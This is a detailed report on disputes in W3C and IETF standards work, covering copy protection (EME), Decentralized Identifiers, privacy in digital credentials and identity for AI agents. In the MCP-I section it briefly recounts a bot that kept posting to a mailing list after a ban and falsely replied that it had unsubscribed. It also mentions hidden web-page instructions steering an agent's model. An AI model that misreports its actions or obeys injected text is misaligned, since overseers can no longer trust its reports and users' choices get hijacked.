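By 2017 Berners-Lee was probably right. All the major browsers supported EME by 2016, and Streaming Media's *W3C Announces Publication of EME as a "Recommendation or Web Standard"* predicted that formal approval would change little commercially. EFF's doubts are stronger for 2012 and 2013, when the companies still had to agree on a design. But browser makers had already shown that they could cooperate outside W3C. In 2004 all of them except Microsoft started an informal group to develop HTML, after W3C put its effort into a successor they did not want. W3C adopted the group's text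 in 2007.

The claim that W3C's version was safer is harder to defend without the covenant. Berners-Lee conceded that the specification did not define how much a sandbox must protect the user, though Firefox and Chrome did use one. Halpin added that pages in a browser often share memory, so a flaw in the module could expose more than the page playing the film. Testing whether a sandbox works requires letting outsiders attack it and publish what they find, and EFF argued that DRM law let W3C's members silence those outsiders.

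EFF made a similar argument about accessibility. W3C had checked that captions and audio descriptions remained usable, which met its usual test. But software that scanned Netflix's whole catalogue for flashing images, to warn people with epilepsy, would have to bypass the encryption.

Berners-Lee agreed that section 1201 put innocent researchers at risk of "dire punishment" and wanted the law changed. He attributed the covenant's failure partly to a lack of leverage and partly to the working group's membership, which did not include the companies most likely to sue. EFF had anticipated the second point by comparing the covenant to W3C's patent policy, which is useful even though the most aggressive patent owners never join.

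A difference from the patent policy may also explain why the covenant failed. Under the patent policy, each member gives up some rights in exchange for protection from the other members' patents. The covenant asked companies to give up rights to benefit outside researchers and future competitors, and Halpin thought vendors saw no clear benefit to themselves.

### What the resignation achieved and cost

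EFF's resignation did not change EME, because W3C published the standard the same day. EFF and its allies had achieved more while working within W3C. W3C's *Reflections on the EME debate*, by its chief executive Jeff Jaffe, credits the critics with improving the specification's security, privacy and accessibility. Jaffe had an interest in saying so, but the Director's decision lists specific edits that followed from objections.

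The covenant went no further at W3C. As a substitute, W3C had drafted voluntary guidelines on how companies should treat researchers who report flaws. Halpin reported that by December 2017 the guidelines had no support, largely because most companies already had their own policies. He suggested asking Microsoft, Google, Apple and Netflix individually to add to their existing policies a promise not to prosecute researchers. This would reach most of the market without a vote, although a company could presumably withdraw its promise later.

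Halpin also knew of no court case involving EME at that point, four years after Netflix had begun using it. This is weak evidence that EFF was wrong, because EFF had mostly warned that people would face threats or never begin their research, and neither necessarily leads to a lawsuit.

There is little reason to credit the resignation with changes to W3C's process. W3C later moved decisions on formal objections from the Director to a council, but in 2017 it had no procedure for replacing Berners-Lee as Director, so it would have needed a new arrangement eventually.

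EFF lost fairly little by leaving. Non-profits paid $7,900 a year for membership, which gave EFF one vote, the same as Google. EFF gave up that vote and the right to start another appeal. It could still comment on drafts in public, and Halpin records that programmers with no connection to W3C had filed objections to EME. Outside W3C, EFF was already suing the US government to overturn section 1201, and the US Copyright Office had recently suggested loosening the section's exemption for encryption research.

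### Staying inside or leaving

Browser makers had far more leverage over W3C than EFF did, because a Web standard is useless if browsers ignore it. When browser makers moved their work on HTML to their own group in 2004, W3C eventually followed them. EFF, which BetaNews (2017) described as the first and possibly the only member to resign over EME, makes no browser. Its departure could embarrass W3C but could not stop anyone from using the standard. Most public-interest groups are in the same position, so threatening to leave gives them little bargaining power.

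The Center for Democracy & Technology stayed in W3C, but its narrower proposal also failed. Staying makes more sense for a group that follows many specifications, because it needs its vote and working relationships for later disputes and a public break puts both at risk. A group that joined to fight a single standard, as EFF upgraded its membership to do, has much less to lose by leaving once the fight is over. Resigning also lets a group tell its supporters plainly that the result was unacceptable, which is difficult while it is still a member.

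When EFF proposed the covenant probably mattered more than its decision to leave. In 2013 it asked W3C to reject the work. It proposed conditions only after Netflix and the browsers had adopted EME, and the Director then overruled EFF partly because the charter did not mention a covenant. The companies might have refused the same terms in 2013 and gone elsewhere, but they still wanted W3C's approval to begin, so EFF probably had the most leverage then.

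## The formal objections to Decentralized Identifiers

In 2021 the browser makers Google, Apple and Mozilla formally objected at W3C to stop the publication of Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs), a standard promoted mainly by small identity companies. W3C overruled them in 2022, but its members kept arguing for years about what the standard still lacked. Meanwhile, W3C changed who judges formal objections.

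### What a Decentralized Identifier is

Other organisations control most of the identifiers people use online. An e-mail provider can close an account, and a social network can give a username to someone else. A Decentralized Identifier (DID) is an identifier that its holder creates and can prove control of with a cryptographic key, so no single company has to issue it.

Suppose the company behind the traveller's hotel agent owns the domain roomfinder.example. Its agent could identify itself as `did:web:roomfinder.example`. The first part marks the string as a DID. The second part, "web", names the method, which is the set of rules for finding the document that goes with the identifier. The rest is whatever that method needs. Under the web method, a hotel that receives this identifier fetches a file called did.json from a fixed folder on the company's website. In shortened form, the file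 might look like this:

```
{
  "id": "did:web:roomfinder.example",
  "verificationMethod": [{
    "id": "did:web:roomfinder.example#key-1",
    "type": "Multikey",
    "controller": "did:web:roomfinder.example",
    "publicKeyMultibase": "z6Mk..."
  }],
  "authentication": ["did:web:roomfinder.example#key-1"]
}
```

The last field of the key entry holds a public key. The hotel sends the agent a random number, the agent signs it with the matching private key, and the hotel checks the signature. If a thief copies the private key, the company can put a new public key in the file and keep the same identifier.

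In the did:key method, the identifier is itself an encoded public key, so the hotel has nothing to look up, but the holder cannot replace a stolen key without changing the identifier. The did:ion method relies on a distributed ledger, a database that many computers maintain jointly.

Supporters mainly want people to be able to leave a provider without losing their identity. The announcement of the standard, W3C (2022), compared DIDs to mobile phone numbers, which customers in many countries can now keep when they change carrier. Stephen Wilson of the Lockstep Group, quoted in The Daily Swig's *DID promises to give web users more control over their digital identities*, thought this overrated identifiers. Businesses mostly want proof of someone's age, licence or qualifications, and outside authorities would still issue that proof.

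### Three objections and the replies

W3C's *Decentralized Identifier Working Group Charter* (2019) barred the group from standardising any particular method. The group wrote rules for the identifier's syntax and the document's format, and left anyone free to create a method. When W3C asked its members to approve these rules in August 2021, 40 agreed and three objected, according to Manu Sporny, who runs the identity company Digital Bazaar and answered for the working group.

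Google argued that a DID is useful only with a method, so nobody could judge the standard's effect on the Web without also reviewing some methods. When the IETF standardised URLs, it defined ten kinds alongside the standard, including http. Google therefore wanted W3C to wait until at least three methods were ready. The text of the objections comes from *14C/ Formal Objections on the DID Spec*, Reed and Sabadello's notes on a conference session. One objection is unsigned in the notes, but it must be Apple's because the other two are signed. Apple wanted at least one method that worked "out of the box". Mozilla doubted that the specification could be fixed and wanted it returned to an early draft.

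The working group tested interoperability differently, by having to show that different methods used the same syntax and document format. Sporny (2021) reported that 47 methods had gone through a test suite of 137 features, and that the vast majority passed every feature they implemented. A program able to read one DID document could therefore largely read the others, but a hotel that supports only did:web cannot find the document for a did:ion identifier. Sporny replied that some companies had shown did:key and did:web working between independent products in a US government programme, and that several W3C members had themselves insisted on keeping methods out of the charter.

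Google's Chris Wilson answered in March 2022 that companies had agreed on those two methods informally, and that a developer could not build them from the proposed standard alone (Le Hegaret, *Report for the DiD Formal Objections*, 2022). Sporny was right that the group had done what its charter required, but developers could do little with the result, as Google argued.

The second objection was that DID methods would multiply. Mozilla saw more than 50 in the registry and concluded that people had stronger incentives to invent a method than to adopt someone else's. Sporny, who by then counted 112, compared them to the 346 registered URL-like schemes, of which people use only a few, and expected the market to settle on a few methods as well. Google thought the fair comparison was with the roughly 15 schemes that existed or were planned when URLs first became a standard, and W3C's Philippe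 Le Hégaret accepted the correction.

Mozilla's prediction has held up better so far. By September 2025 there were more than 200 methods, and the *2025-09-16 Meeting Notes* (2025) of ToIP, an identity-standards group, record that the market "did not decide". The count probably overstates the confusion, since many registered methods may have hardly any users, while the social network Bluesky's method has several million identifiers.

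Mozilla's third objection was to the energy used by methods that rely on proof-of-work blockchains, in which computers compete for the right to add records by solving puzzles that deliberately require heavy computation. Mozilla pointed out that Bitcoin uses more electricity than most countries and wanted W3C to block such systems even as an option. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which did not formally object, had asked only that each method's designers assess its energy needs. Sporny replied that whether the consumption was worthwhile depended on the user, and that the group was writing guidance on it. This was the group's weakest answer, because W3C could have refused to list wasteful methods in its own registry, even though it could not stop people from inventing them.

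Google and Mozilla also complained that some "decentralized" methods ran on a single server. The group had not agreed on a definition of decentralisation, so it had published 36 criteria that people could use to judge each method themselves.

### The 2022 decision

On 30 June 2022 Ralph Swick, acting for Tim Berners-Lee, overruled all three objections. He had considered input from the objectors, the working group and the Technical Architecture Group, W3C's panel on the design of the Web, according to W3C's *Disposition of comments and Director's decision on DiD 1.0* (2022). He found enough proof that people could implement the specification. He reasoned that later work often improves a first standard and called this "a feature, not a flaw".

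The decision also included a request that the group "should" deliver one or more standard methods in its next charter period and demonstrate interoperable implementations. Members could debate decentralisation and energy when they reviewed those methods. Swick thus accepted much of what Google said was missing but would not delay the standard for it. Le Hégaret later told a participant that "should" did not mean "must", so the group was free to disagree. W3C published the standard on 19 July.

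### The dispute over standard methods

The participant was Joe Andrieu, whose consultancy, Legendary Requirements, uses DIDs. He thought that letting the group in charge of the core standard also pick methods would undermine the decentralisation that DIDs were meant to provide. The group's chairs thought Swick's decision required them to include methods as optional work, and in March 2023 they added methods to the draft charter despite significant dissent.

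Andrieu (2023), who was one of the parties, gives a dated account of what followed. He appealed in April. In a survey of the group, 40 people favoured sending the draft charter to W3C's members and six opposed it, but the survey offered no alternative text. In July W3C's staff rejected the appeal but agreed that the group had no consensus. They sent the draft to the members in August. By then they had extended the old charter five times, and Le Hégaret argued that the members deserved to be asked. Andrieu and Grant both filed formal objections, and Grant wanted separate groups for methods.

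An invited expert who did not belong to any W3C member also objected. In W3C's *Formal Objection to Advancing DID Working Group Charter to AC Review*, the expert complained that the discussion had moved to channels open only to members' representatives, and that the 2021 objections behind the change had been kept secret from invited experts.

The objectors got most of what they wanted. W3C revised the charter, nobody objected to the new one, and W3C closed the cases in April 2024. Under W3C's *Decentralized Identifier Working Group Charter* (2024), the group works on "DID Resolution", the general procedure for turning any DID into its document, and may not specify methods. Before DID Resolution can become a standard, at least two openly specified methods must each have two independent implementations. This meets part of Google's objection without making the group choose preferred methods.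 Andrieu had sounded out the 2021 objectors in May 2023 and thought a focus on resolution would satisfy at least two of them.

Progress has been slow. In early March 2026, version 1.1 of the core standard became a Candidate Recommendation, the stage at which W3C invites developers to test a specification (W3C, *Decentralized Identifier Working Group*, 2026). DID Resolution reached the same stage on 6 August, according to PPC Land (2026). Two weeks earlier, Sporny had proposed meeting the charter's test with two resolvers that support did:key and did:web (W3C meeting log, 2026). That would satisfy the charter, but Google had said in 2022 that these two methods were not enough for the group's own goals.

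Supporters of standard methods have proposed a separate working group to standardise at least one method of each of three types: those that need no registry (such as did:key), those that use Web technology, and those that are fully decentralised. Andrieu objected again, arguing in W3C's *DID Methods WG Charter Discussion* (2025) that an identifier tied to a domain name is not decentralised, because its holder has to pay an approved party for the domain. He also disliked deciding by vote, because people had offered to support his method if he supported theirs. Sporny asked whether leaving out Web-based methods was the only way to avoid a formal objection from Legendary Requirements, and Andrieu answered, "currently yes". The charter was still a draft in April 2026, almost four years after Swick's request.

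### How the W3C Council works

In June 2023, W3C's new process rules moved decisions on formal objections from the Director to a council made up of the Technical Architecture Group, the chief executive and the Advisory Board, which advises on W3C's management.

1. Someone registers an objection with W3C's staff. Any individual may do this, including people with no connection to a member.
2. The staff look for a compromise. Under the 2023 rules, if they find none, they must start forming a council within 90 days of the objection.
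3. The council should convene within 45 days after that.
4. It tries again for agreement, then upholds or overrules the objection and publishes its reasons.

Sporny criticised the council's design while the DID case was open, because employees of the objecting companies might sit on the council that judged their objections. The rules allow members to withdraw or be dismissed. In a 2026 case, Marcos Cáceres, an editor of the disputed specification, gave up his seat.

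As of July 2026, W3C listed ten completed cases under the permanent rules. Councils overruled the objections in five cases and upheld an objection in one, which concerned a plan to mark as obsolete a standard for making phones vibrate. In three others, the potential Council members adopted the staff's recommendation without full deliberation, and in one they delegated the decision to the chief executive.

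The list leaves out compromises that people reached before a ruling, so it understates how often objections led to changes. Google, Apple and Mozilla all objected to a charter for W3C's captioning group because it seemed to let a feature become a standard with only one implementation. Google and Apple withdrew their objections after the group changed the text, and the trial council overruled only Mozilla's (W3C, 2023). That case took 396 days from the end of the members' review, including 215 for a stage that should take at most 90.

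A later objection, made in February 2026, was settled faster. The objector argued that a W3C specification for presenting digital credentials was harder to review and implement because it depended on an ISO standard that people have to buy. The council unanimously overruled the objection in June because many governments' digital driving licences rely on the ISO standard. But in its report (W3C, 2026), the council called the decision a narrow exception and recommended that groups wanting another one document who could no longer review or implement their work.

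### When an objection helps a minority

The best-known recent objectors at W3C were browser makers, and two of them are among the largest companies in the world. They can pay staff to follow many specifications and can refuse to implement those they dislike. At the conference session on the DID objections, one participant said that adopting the standard without the browser vendors would not be a "huge victory". A formal objection adds little to that power, and small companies may reasonably resent it. Markus Sabadello, an editor of the DID standard, told The Daily Swig that some supporters suspected the objections were a strategic move to protect business models based on centralised control.

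There is little evidence for that motive. Google's remedy would have delayed DIDs by perhaps a year or more, but it would probably have made them more useful. An environmental charity could have made some of Mozilla's arguments, such as the one about electricity. The three companies were also a small minority in this dispute, and they lost.

Andrieu had much less power than the 2021 objectors and got more of what he wanted. One reason is that he objected to a charter. W3C cannot start the work without one, so delay favoured him. The 2021 objectors were trying to stop a finished specification with 47 implementations, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had the same difficulty in its 2017 appeal over copy protection. Andrieu also had a specific alternative that his opponents could accept, which was to work on resolution without methods. Any minority can use this power to delay, and those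 who think the lack of standard methods holds DIDs back have good reason to dislike how one company can use it.

He had co-chaired the W3C community group where DIDs began, edited two of the working group's documents, and travelled to a members' meeting in France to talk to the earlier objectors. Even with this experience, it took him a year from his appeal to get a charter he could accept.

### Appeals at the IETF

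At the IETF, people raise objections in a group's ordinary discussion, and the formal tool is an appeal after a decision. Under RFC 2026, the IETF's long-standing process rules, someone who disagrees with a working group can appeal on the grounds that it did not adequately consider their views, or that it made a technical choice bad enough to jeopardise the result.

| | W3C formal objection | IETF appeal |
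|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Any individual | Any individual |
| When | Before W3C puts the decision into effect | Within two months of the decision becoming public |
| Who hears it | Staff, then a council | Chairs, area director, IESG, then the Internet Architecture Board |
| Time to decide | 90 days to start a council, 45 to convene it, about 45 to rule | A "reasonable" period |
| Effect if it succeeds | W3C changes or drops the decision | The decision usually goes back to the people who made it |

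The Internet Architecture Board can annul an IESG decision but cannot replace it with its own. The Internet Society's trustees can hear a further complaint, but only one claiming that the rules themselves are unfair.

For a minority, a W3C objection is usually a stronger tool than an IETF appeal because it delays the specification, while the IETF's rules do not require work to stop during an appeal. But an objector at the IETF can get an answer much earlier, by e-mail and without a formal filing, and can read the whole argument. A non-member can object at W3C but may be unable to see the members' discussion of the objection, as the invited expert found.

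Objecting is free in both processes, but doing it well takes months of reading drafts and minutes, and even large organisations do not always find the time. When W3C's members voted on the original DID charter in 2019, Google did not respond and Apple abstained. Mozilla opposed the charter but did not file a formal objection, saying it lacked the capacity to make the argument.

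## Privacy objections to verifiable credentials and identity wallets

Verifiable credentials are signed statements that can prove a fact such as a customer's age, which Decentralized Identifiers cannot do. Governments now issue driving licences and identity cards that work the same way. Privacy groups, cryptographers and browser makers have objected to parts of the design. Some of their objections also apply to AI agents, because companies are adopting the same technology to show what an agent is allowed to do.

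### How an age check works

Suppose the traveller orders wine online and the shop has to confirm that she is over 18. The issuer is the licensing agency that signed her digital driving licence. The holder is the traveller, who keeps the licence in a wallet, an app that stores credentials and presents them when she agrees. The verifier is the shop.

A customer who gives a shop a photograph of her plastic licence reveals her name, address and date of birth, even if the shop needs only one fact about her. With selective disclosure, her wallet reveals only that fact. A common method uses hashes, which are short fingerprints of data that are impractical to reverse.

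1. The agency combines each fact, such as "over 18: yes", with a random number and hashes the result. Without the random number, anyone could identify the fact by hashing "yes" and "no".
2. The agency signs the list of hashes and sends it to the wallet, along with the facts and the random numbers.
3. The shop asks for the "over 18" fact. If the traveller agrees, her wallet sends the signed list, that one fact and its random number.
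4. The shop hashes the fact with the number, finds the result on the list and checks the agency's signature.

The shop never sees her name, but it receives the list and the signature, which are the same every time she uses the licence. If she later proves her age to a gambling site, the shop and the site can compare signatures and discover that they have the same customer. If she gave the shop a delivery address, the gambling site can then learn her name. The agency made the signature, so it can also recognise her if either business sends it the signature.

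The shop may also need to know whether the licence is still valid. The easiest way to check is to ask the agency, which then learns where and when she used it. Privacy advocates call this "phoning home". The agency can instead publish one list with the status of many licences, and the shop can download the whole list without revealing whose licence it is checking. But her position on that list is another fixed number, which can also link her visits unless it changes.

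### Single-use credentials and zero-knowledge proofs

One remedy is for the agency to issue a batch of copies, each with a different signature, and for the wallet to use each copy once. The shop and the gambling site can then no longer match their records, but the agency still knows which copies it gave to whom.

The stronger remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The wallet proves that it holds a validly signed licence stating that its holder is over 18, without showing the signature. Each proof is different, so the shop and the agency cannot trace it to her even by working together. Cryptographers call credentials that work this way anonymous credentials. Practical versions have existed for 25 years, according to *Anonymous Credentials for the EUDI Wallet* (Flamini, Lehmann and Zacharakis, 2026).

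| | Same signature each time | Single-use copies | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can two verifiers link her visits? | Yes | No | No |
| Can a verifier and the issuer link them together? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main drawback | Tracking | The issuer must sign many copies | Lending a credential is harder to detect |

Privacy protections do little for a credential holder if the wallet also discloses their name or licence number. Even an anonymous proof normally reveals the issuer, which may reveal the holder's nationality. Flamini and colleagues have a method that hides the issuer among as many as 64 issuers and keeps the proof under 5 kilobytes.

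The drawback in the last column is serious because a whole school of children could use one adult's licence to pass age checks without anyone noticing. Designers usually respond by tying the credential to a key locked inside the phone's secure chip. Today's chips use ECDSA signatures, which are poorly suited to zero-knowledge proofs. The same researchers roughly estimate that a proof takes about 10 milliseconds with a better-suited signature and 350 to 400 milliseconds with ECDSA. Either is fast enough for a checkout, so speed is no longer a good reason to avoid zero-knowledge proofs. Quantum computers are a more lasting concern because a powerful one could be used to forge many of these proofs.

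### The "No Phone Home" statement

On 2 June 2025 more than 80 organisations and experts published a statement asking authorities to favour identity systems that cannot phone home at all. The signatories included the ACLU, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Bruce Schneier, the chief privacy officer of Utah, and chief executives of digital identity companies, some of whom presumably sell alternatives. They objected to the capability even when it is inactive, because "even inactively, it will eventually be used", according to the text in Commsrisk's *Experts and NGOs Back ‘No Phone Home’ Campaign Against Digital ID*.

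Much of the argument that followed was about the ISO standard for mobile driving licences. The standard includes a method called server retrieval, in which the verifier contacts the issuer instead of relying only on the phone. The ACLU made a broader claim in its release *Digital Identity Leaders and Privacy Experts Sound the Alarm* (2025), saying that digital licences "are being built" to notify the government at every use. Thirteen states already had digital licences by then, but the release did not name one whose licence notified the government. The ACLU also worried that a government able to see each use could block people from using their IDs. It has given state legislatures a list of 12 technical and policy conditions for an acceptable system.

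The Identity & Access Forum (2025), an industry group, replied in July that critics had misrepresented the ISO standard and its annex of privacy recommendations. It said it supported optional systems with transparent consent. However, the signatories had objected to the capability itself, which a recommendation leaves in place. The wallet company MATTR was more sympathetic and called the conversation "timely and essential" in *Thoughts on solving modern identity challenges* (2025).

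W3C's Verifiable Credentials 2.0 standard already barred a form of phoning home, in which a status check tells the issuer that a verifier is interested in a particular person. Blockchain Commons pointed this out when it signed the statement. The standard was published two weeks before the statement, so the campaign cannot take credit for the rule. The rule also has a gap, because W3C credentials can include an address for fetching a fresh copy, as Oliver Terbu noted in an email exchange with Tobias Looker of MATTR. W3C advises against using this feature for private data, but nothing technical stops a verifier from using it much like server retrieval.

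### Cryptographers and the EU wallet

Under Article 5a(16) of the European Union's digital identity regulation, the wallet's technical framework must not let issuers obtain data that allows them to track or link a user's transactions. The framework must also enable techniques that "ensure unlinkability", a word misprinted as "unlikeability" in the published 2024 text and corrected in April 2025.

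The technical design of the EU's proposed digital identity wallet did not meet the requirement that a user's transactions be unlinkable. *Cryptographers' Feedback on the EU Digital Identity's ARF*, published in June 2024, argued that the wallet relied on cryptography never designed for such privacy, and that fixing this would require a larger redesign. Issuing credentials in batches of single-use copies could stop shops from linking a user's records with each other, but a shop and an issuer could still link them by comparing theirs.

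Two years later the wallet still did not use anonymous credentials. Flamini and colleagues say this is because the wallet may use only cryptography on an approved list, which does not include zero-knowledge proofs, and because phones' secure hardware does not support them. They also concede that the first main use, a national identity card, has little need for anonymous credentials, since a bank opening an account has to know who the customer is, and they would start with age checks instead. Moro, in *So Many Anonymous Credentials, So Little Adoption*, similarly blames the existing infrastructure more than indifference to privacy.

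The wallet's design process probably contributed too. epicenter.works, a digital-rights group, complained that the expert group working on the wallet had until recently been closed to civil society and academics. Outsiders therefore had a say in the law's requirements but little in the engineering meant to meet them. Member states must offer wallets by the end of 2026, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #3/2025* (2025). That leaves no time for a redesign before launch. ETSI is developing a separate standard for a wallet with zero-knowledge proofs.

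### The Digital Credentials API and demands for identification

The wine shop's website also needs a way to reach the wallet. Sites have used QR codes and special links that open an app. With W3C's Digital Credentials API, the specification in the dispute over the paywalled ISO standard, the browser passes on the request instead. The user clicks a button, the browser or phone shows who is asking, and the user chooses a credential or refuses.

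When W3C proposed to give this work to a working group, one member formally objected. Le Hégaret's public notice of September 2024 did not identify the member. The objection rested mainly on the Jevons paradox, the observation that total use of something may rise when it becomes easier to use. The member argued that more sites would ask for a government ID if they could do it with a few lines of code. It added that about 850 million people have no legal identity, by a World Bank estimate, and would lose access to those sites. It also expected trust to concentrate in a few approved wallets and operating systems.

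A W3C council overruled the objection in February 2025 but recommended that the working group address the concerns. W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG) then agreed with most of the objector's concerns while still supporting the work. Its finding, *Preventing Abuse of Digital Credentials* (2025), states that sites should ask for credentials only in exceptional cases.

The main evidence for this finding is Aadhaar, India's identity scheme. India's Supreme Court struck down its use by private bodies in 2018, but people without Aadhaar still had trouble with employers and other businesses. In 2025 the government opened it to any organisation, which affects roughly a billion people. Aadhaar is good evidence that optional identification tends to become compulsory, but weaker evidence about browsers, because it spread through government policy and business habit.

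The API's supporters reply that these credentials are already spreading because of regulation and demand, and that a browser protects people better than QR codes do. Berners-Lee made a similar argument for standardising copy protection. The argument looks stronger for credentials because governments themselves issue them, and the API's supporters have largely prevailed. Corbado, a vendor of sign-in software, reports that Chrome and Safari have shipped the API. Mozilla's formal position is still negative, but its developers have begun adding support to Firefox.

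Supporters also propose checking who is requesting the data. Under the EU law, businesses must register before they can request data from a wallet, and they may ask only for what they registered. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, is working on a way for wallets to check that a website is legitimate. But its *Accelerating Digital Identity at Scale* (2026) also aims to reduce "friction for issuers and relying parties" (verifiers), and the objector feared exactly this easing of requests for verifiers. A legitimate shop can still ask for identification it does not need, so the EU's limit on what each business may request answers the objection better than a check on the business's identity.

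### What changed in the API's text

In May 2025 Martin Thomson of Mozilla asked the working group to delay its first official draft until the text had more substance. Nick Doty of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that people would mistake documenting the risks for reducing them. In his reply, Doty wrote that most of the work on design changes had yet to be done.

W3C's *Digital Credentials* (2026), in its draft of 30 November 2026, largely supports his view. Section 11.4.1.2 names the Jevons paradox and lists the likely harms, including surveillance and the exclusion of people without credentials. Section 11.3.1.3 calls for protocols to support ways to avoid or reduce phoning home. But all of section 11 is explanatory, so browser makers can ignore it and still comply. The editors have left open whether W3C can require unlinkability or private revocation checks.

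Some protections are binding. A site can open a request only if the user has just clicked something, and the user must give permission. The site receives the same error whether the user or the browser refused.

At least one reviewer's comment led to an addition to the draft. When the TAG closed its review in December 2025 as "satisfied with concerns", Lola (2025) noted for the group that the draft did not cover private browsing. Section 11.7.1 now covers it, and warns that a wallet may reuse the same key in a private session, which would let a site recognise the user. The TAG also wanted a requirement that prompts work with assistive technology, but in the November draft this is still only a recommendation ("should").

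The dispute also led to W3C's *Threat Model for Decentralized Credentials*, which covers social harms as well as technical attacks. In April 2026, W3C staff expected the standard to be finished in 2027, so the explanatory clauses could still become binding.

### Delegation credentials for agents

On 7 April 2026 Rosalyn Curato and Dylan Hobbs of Vouched, an identity company, presented MCP-I to W3C's Credentials Community Group. MCP-I adds identity and delegation to the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP normally uses OAuth to approve an agent's connection to a server, while MCP-I can require separate approval for each tool on that server. According to W3C Credentials Community Group's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026), Hobbs demonstrated MCP-I with a shop that sells hammers.

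1. The agent browsed the catalogue. The shop had not restricted this tool, so the agent needed no approval.
2. It tried to check out. The server blocked the call and returned a link.
3. Hobbs, acting as the customer, opened the link and saw which agent wanted to use which tool.
4. He approved, which created a delegation credential, a verifiable credential recording the user, the agent, the permitted actions and a time limit.
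5. The agent called the checkout tool again with the credential, and the order went through.

The agent's key signs a proof for each call, and the server's owner keeps the resulting log. Vouched has donated the specification to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group.

Manu Sporny warned that some of the specification's examples used outdated cryptography, and asked whether a thief who stole a session could act as the agent. Hobbs thought the thief could not, because they would lack the agent's key. Mahmoud Alkhraishi, one of the chairs, could not find where the specification says an agent keeps its keys and credentials. Nobody asked in the first 55 minutes whether shops could use the credentials to track customers.

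The same meeting had opened with the case of a bot that had been posting to the group's mailing list despite a ban. Joe Andrieu e-mailed the bot asking it to unsubscribe, and it replied that it had, but the chairs had to remove it. A merchant should likewise be able to revoke an agent's access without the agent's cooperation.

### Which objections carry over to agents

The linkability problem is almost the same for agents. If the traveller's agent signs with the same key at the airline, the hotel and the wine shop, the three businesses can match her purchases as easily as they could with the signature on her licence. The delegation credential also identifies the user who granted it. Hobbs was leaning towards a separate key for each session, which would help if the agent never reused one elsewhere. With a zero-knowledge proof, the hotel could confirm that someone had authorised a $400 booking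 without learning who. Tracing an agent's mistake would then depend, as before, on a third party able to recover the user's name.

Phoning home may become a bigger problem with agents. An agent can do damage within minutes, so a merchant has good reason to check for revocation at every purchase. If one company answers those checks, it gets a log of everything the agent buys. The company that runs the agent probably has that log already, but a separate identity provider would not otherwise have it. The objection also applies to companies' own agents. Stoecker (2025) argued that "No Phone Home" should cover business confidentiality. Without that protection, a supplier's identity provider could learn who the supplier's customers are.

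Of the privacy concerns about digital credentials, agents probably add most to the worry that people will be asked for identification more often. The Digital Credentials API covers credentials about people and is designed for situations where someone is there to click. A person who has to approve each request may notice that a wine shop is asking for too much information, or get annoyed and leave. An agent with a reusable credential can answer a hundred requests without interrupting its user. This is convenient, but it removes most of what discouraged sites from asking. When Sporny asked whether Vouched was looking at identity checks on the business or person behind an agent, Hobbs said that it was. If merchants come to expect such checks, people without accepted documents could also lose the use of agents.

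Other objections are weaker. A delegation credential does not need a birth date, address or gender marker, so it can reveal much less than a driving licence. Tying a credential to one phone also matters less, because a traveller can keep her licence on the phone and give the agent a separate, narrower credential.

W3C's *Agent Identity Registry Protocol Community Group* lists seven areas of work, none of which is privacy. All four groups it expects to coordinate with work on identity or credentials. Its participants decide what it produces, so a privacy advocate could join and propose an eighth area now, before the group commits to a credential format.

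## Authentication and delegation for AI agents at the IETF

W3C's community groups are mostly discussing new credentials for agents, while the IETF's main effort builds on standards that companies already use, above all OAuth. Its central document is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues. The six authors work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. By 9 September 2026 the WIMSE working group had adopted the document and renamed it draft-ietf-wimse-aims, according to its status page.

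The WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) group works on how one running program, or workload, proves its identity to another when different organisations or cloud providers run them.

### How the draft reached WIMSE

The draft grew out of frustration with other proposals for agent identity. One co-author recalls in IDPro's *Assembly Required* that every new scheme reinvented token formats and credentials that OAuth and similar standards already provided. Four of the six co-authors posted a first version on 2 March and announced it to the OAuth and WIMSE groups and to a mailing list on agent-to-agent protocols. Nick Steele of OpenAI and Aaron Parecki of Okta joined in later versions. Kasselman and colleagues wrote in their slides for the IETF's March meeting that "we need guardrails as soon as possible" and that the work must build on several decades of experience with identity.

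According to the minutes, IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), nobody opposed working on the draft when WIMSE discussed it on 3 June, but several supporters had complaints. Yaron Sheffer said it felt like a "shopping list of standards" and left unclear whether WIMSE's methods and OAuth could each work alone. Flemming Andreasen asked for it to cover chains of several agents. Paul Carleton, speaking from the MCP side, said every conversation with large companies turned to how agents authenticate, and he wanted specific example deployments.

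Pieter Kasselman, who leads the draft and co-chairs WIMSE, told the meeting that he was torn, because a call for adoption might focus attention but the group also had older documents to finish. His co-chair Justin Richer postponed the call because the IETF's leadership would not let the group take on more work until it had dealt with those documents. Richer also said that adoption was only a question of whether WIMSE should tackle the problem, with the draft as a starting point, so adoption is weak evidence that the group agrees with the details. Adoption gave the group control of the text, so the authors now need its consensus on the contents, and anyone on the mailing list can propose a change.

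Other companies are already building on the framework. In August, *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an individual draft from Anthropic, adapted it for platforms that host many agents for each customer. A service would decide once to trust the platform, which could then create agents without registering each one.

### The layers of the framework

Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as an ordinary program that calls a language model in a loop. The traveller's own agent, called the trip agent in the rest of this section, sends the model her request and any other information it has. The model's output selects a tool, such as an airline's search service. The trip agent calls the tool, adds the result to what it sends the model, and repeats until the task is done.

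Because the agent is a program, it can hold the credentials itself and keep them from the model, as Kasselman and colleagues require. Hidden instructions in a web page might still make the model choose the wrong hotel, but the model cannot leak a key it never receives.

IETF documents give capitalised words fixed meanings. MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a rule that implementers may break for a good reason, and MAY marks an option. The draft was submitted as an informational document, so even a MUST binds only products that claim to follow the draft. The table lists the layers in the 6 July version, the last under the old name.

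| Layer | What it does | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Names the agent | Each agent MUST have exactly one |
| Credentials | Prove that the agent controls its name | MUST expire; SHOULD be short-lived |
| Provisioning | Gives a running agent its credentials and renews them | Some check on the agent's software and surroundings, of the operator's choosing |
| Authentication | Shows the credentials to a tool, model or other agent | Several methods allowed |
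| Authorization | Decides what the agent may do | OAuth; agents SHOULD ask for the least access that the task needs |
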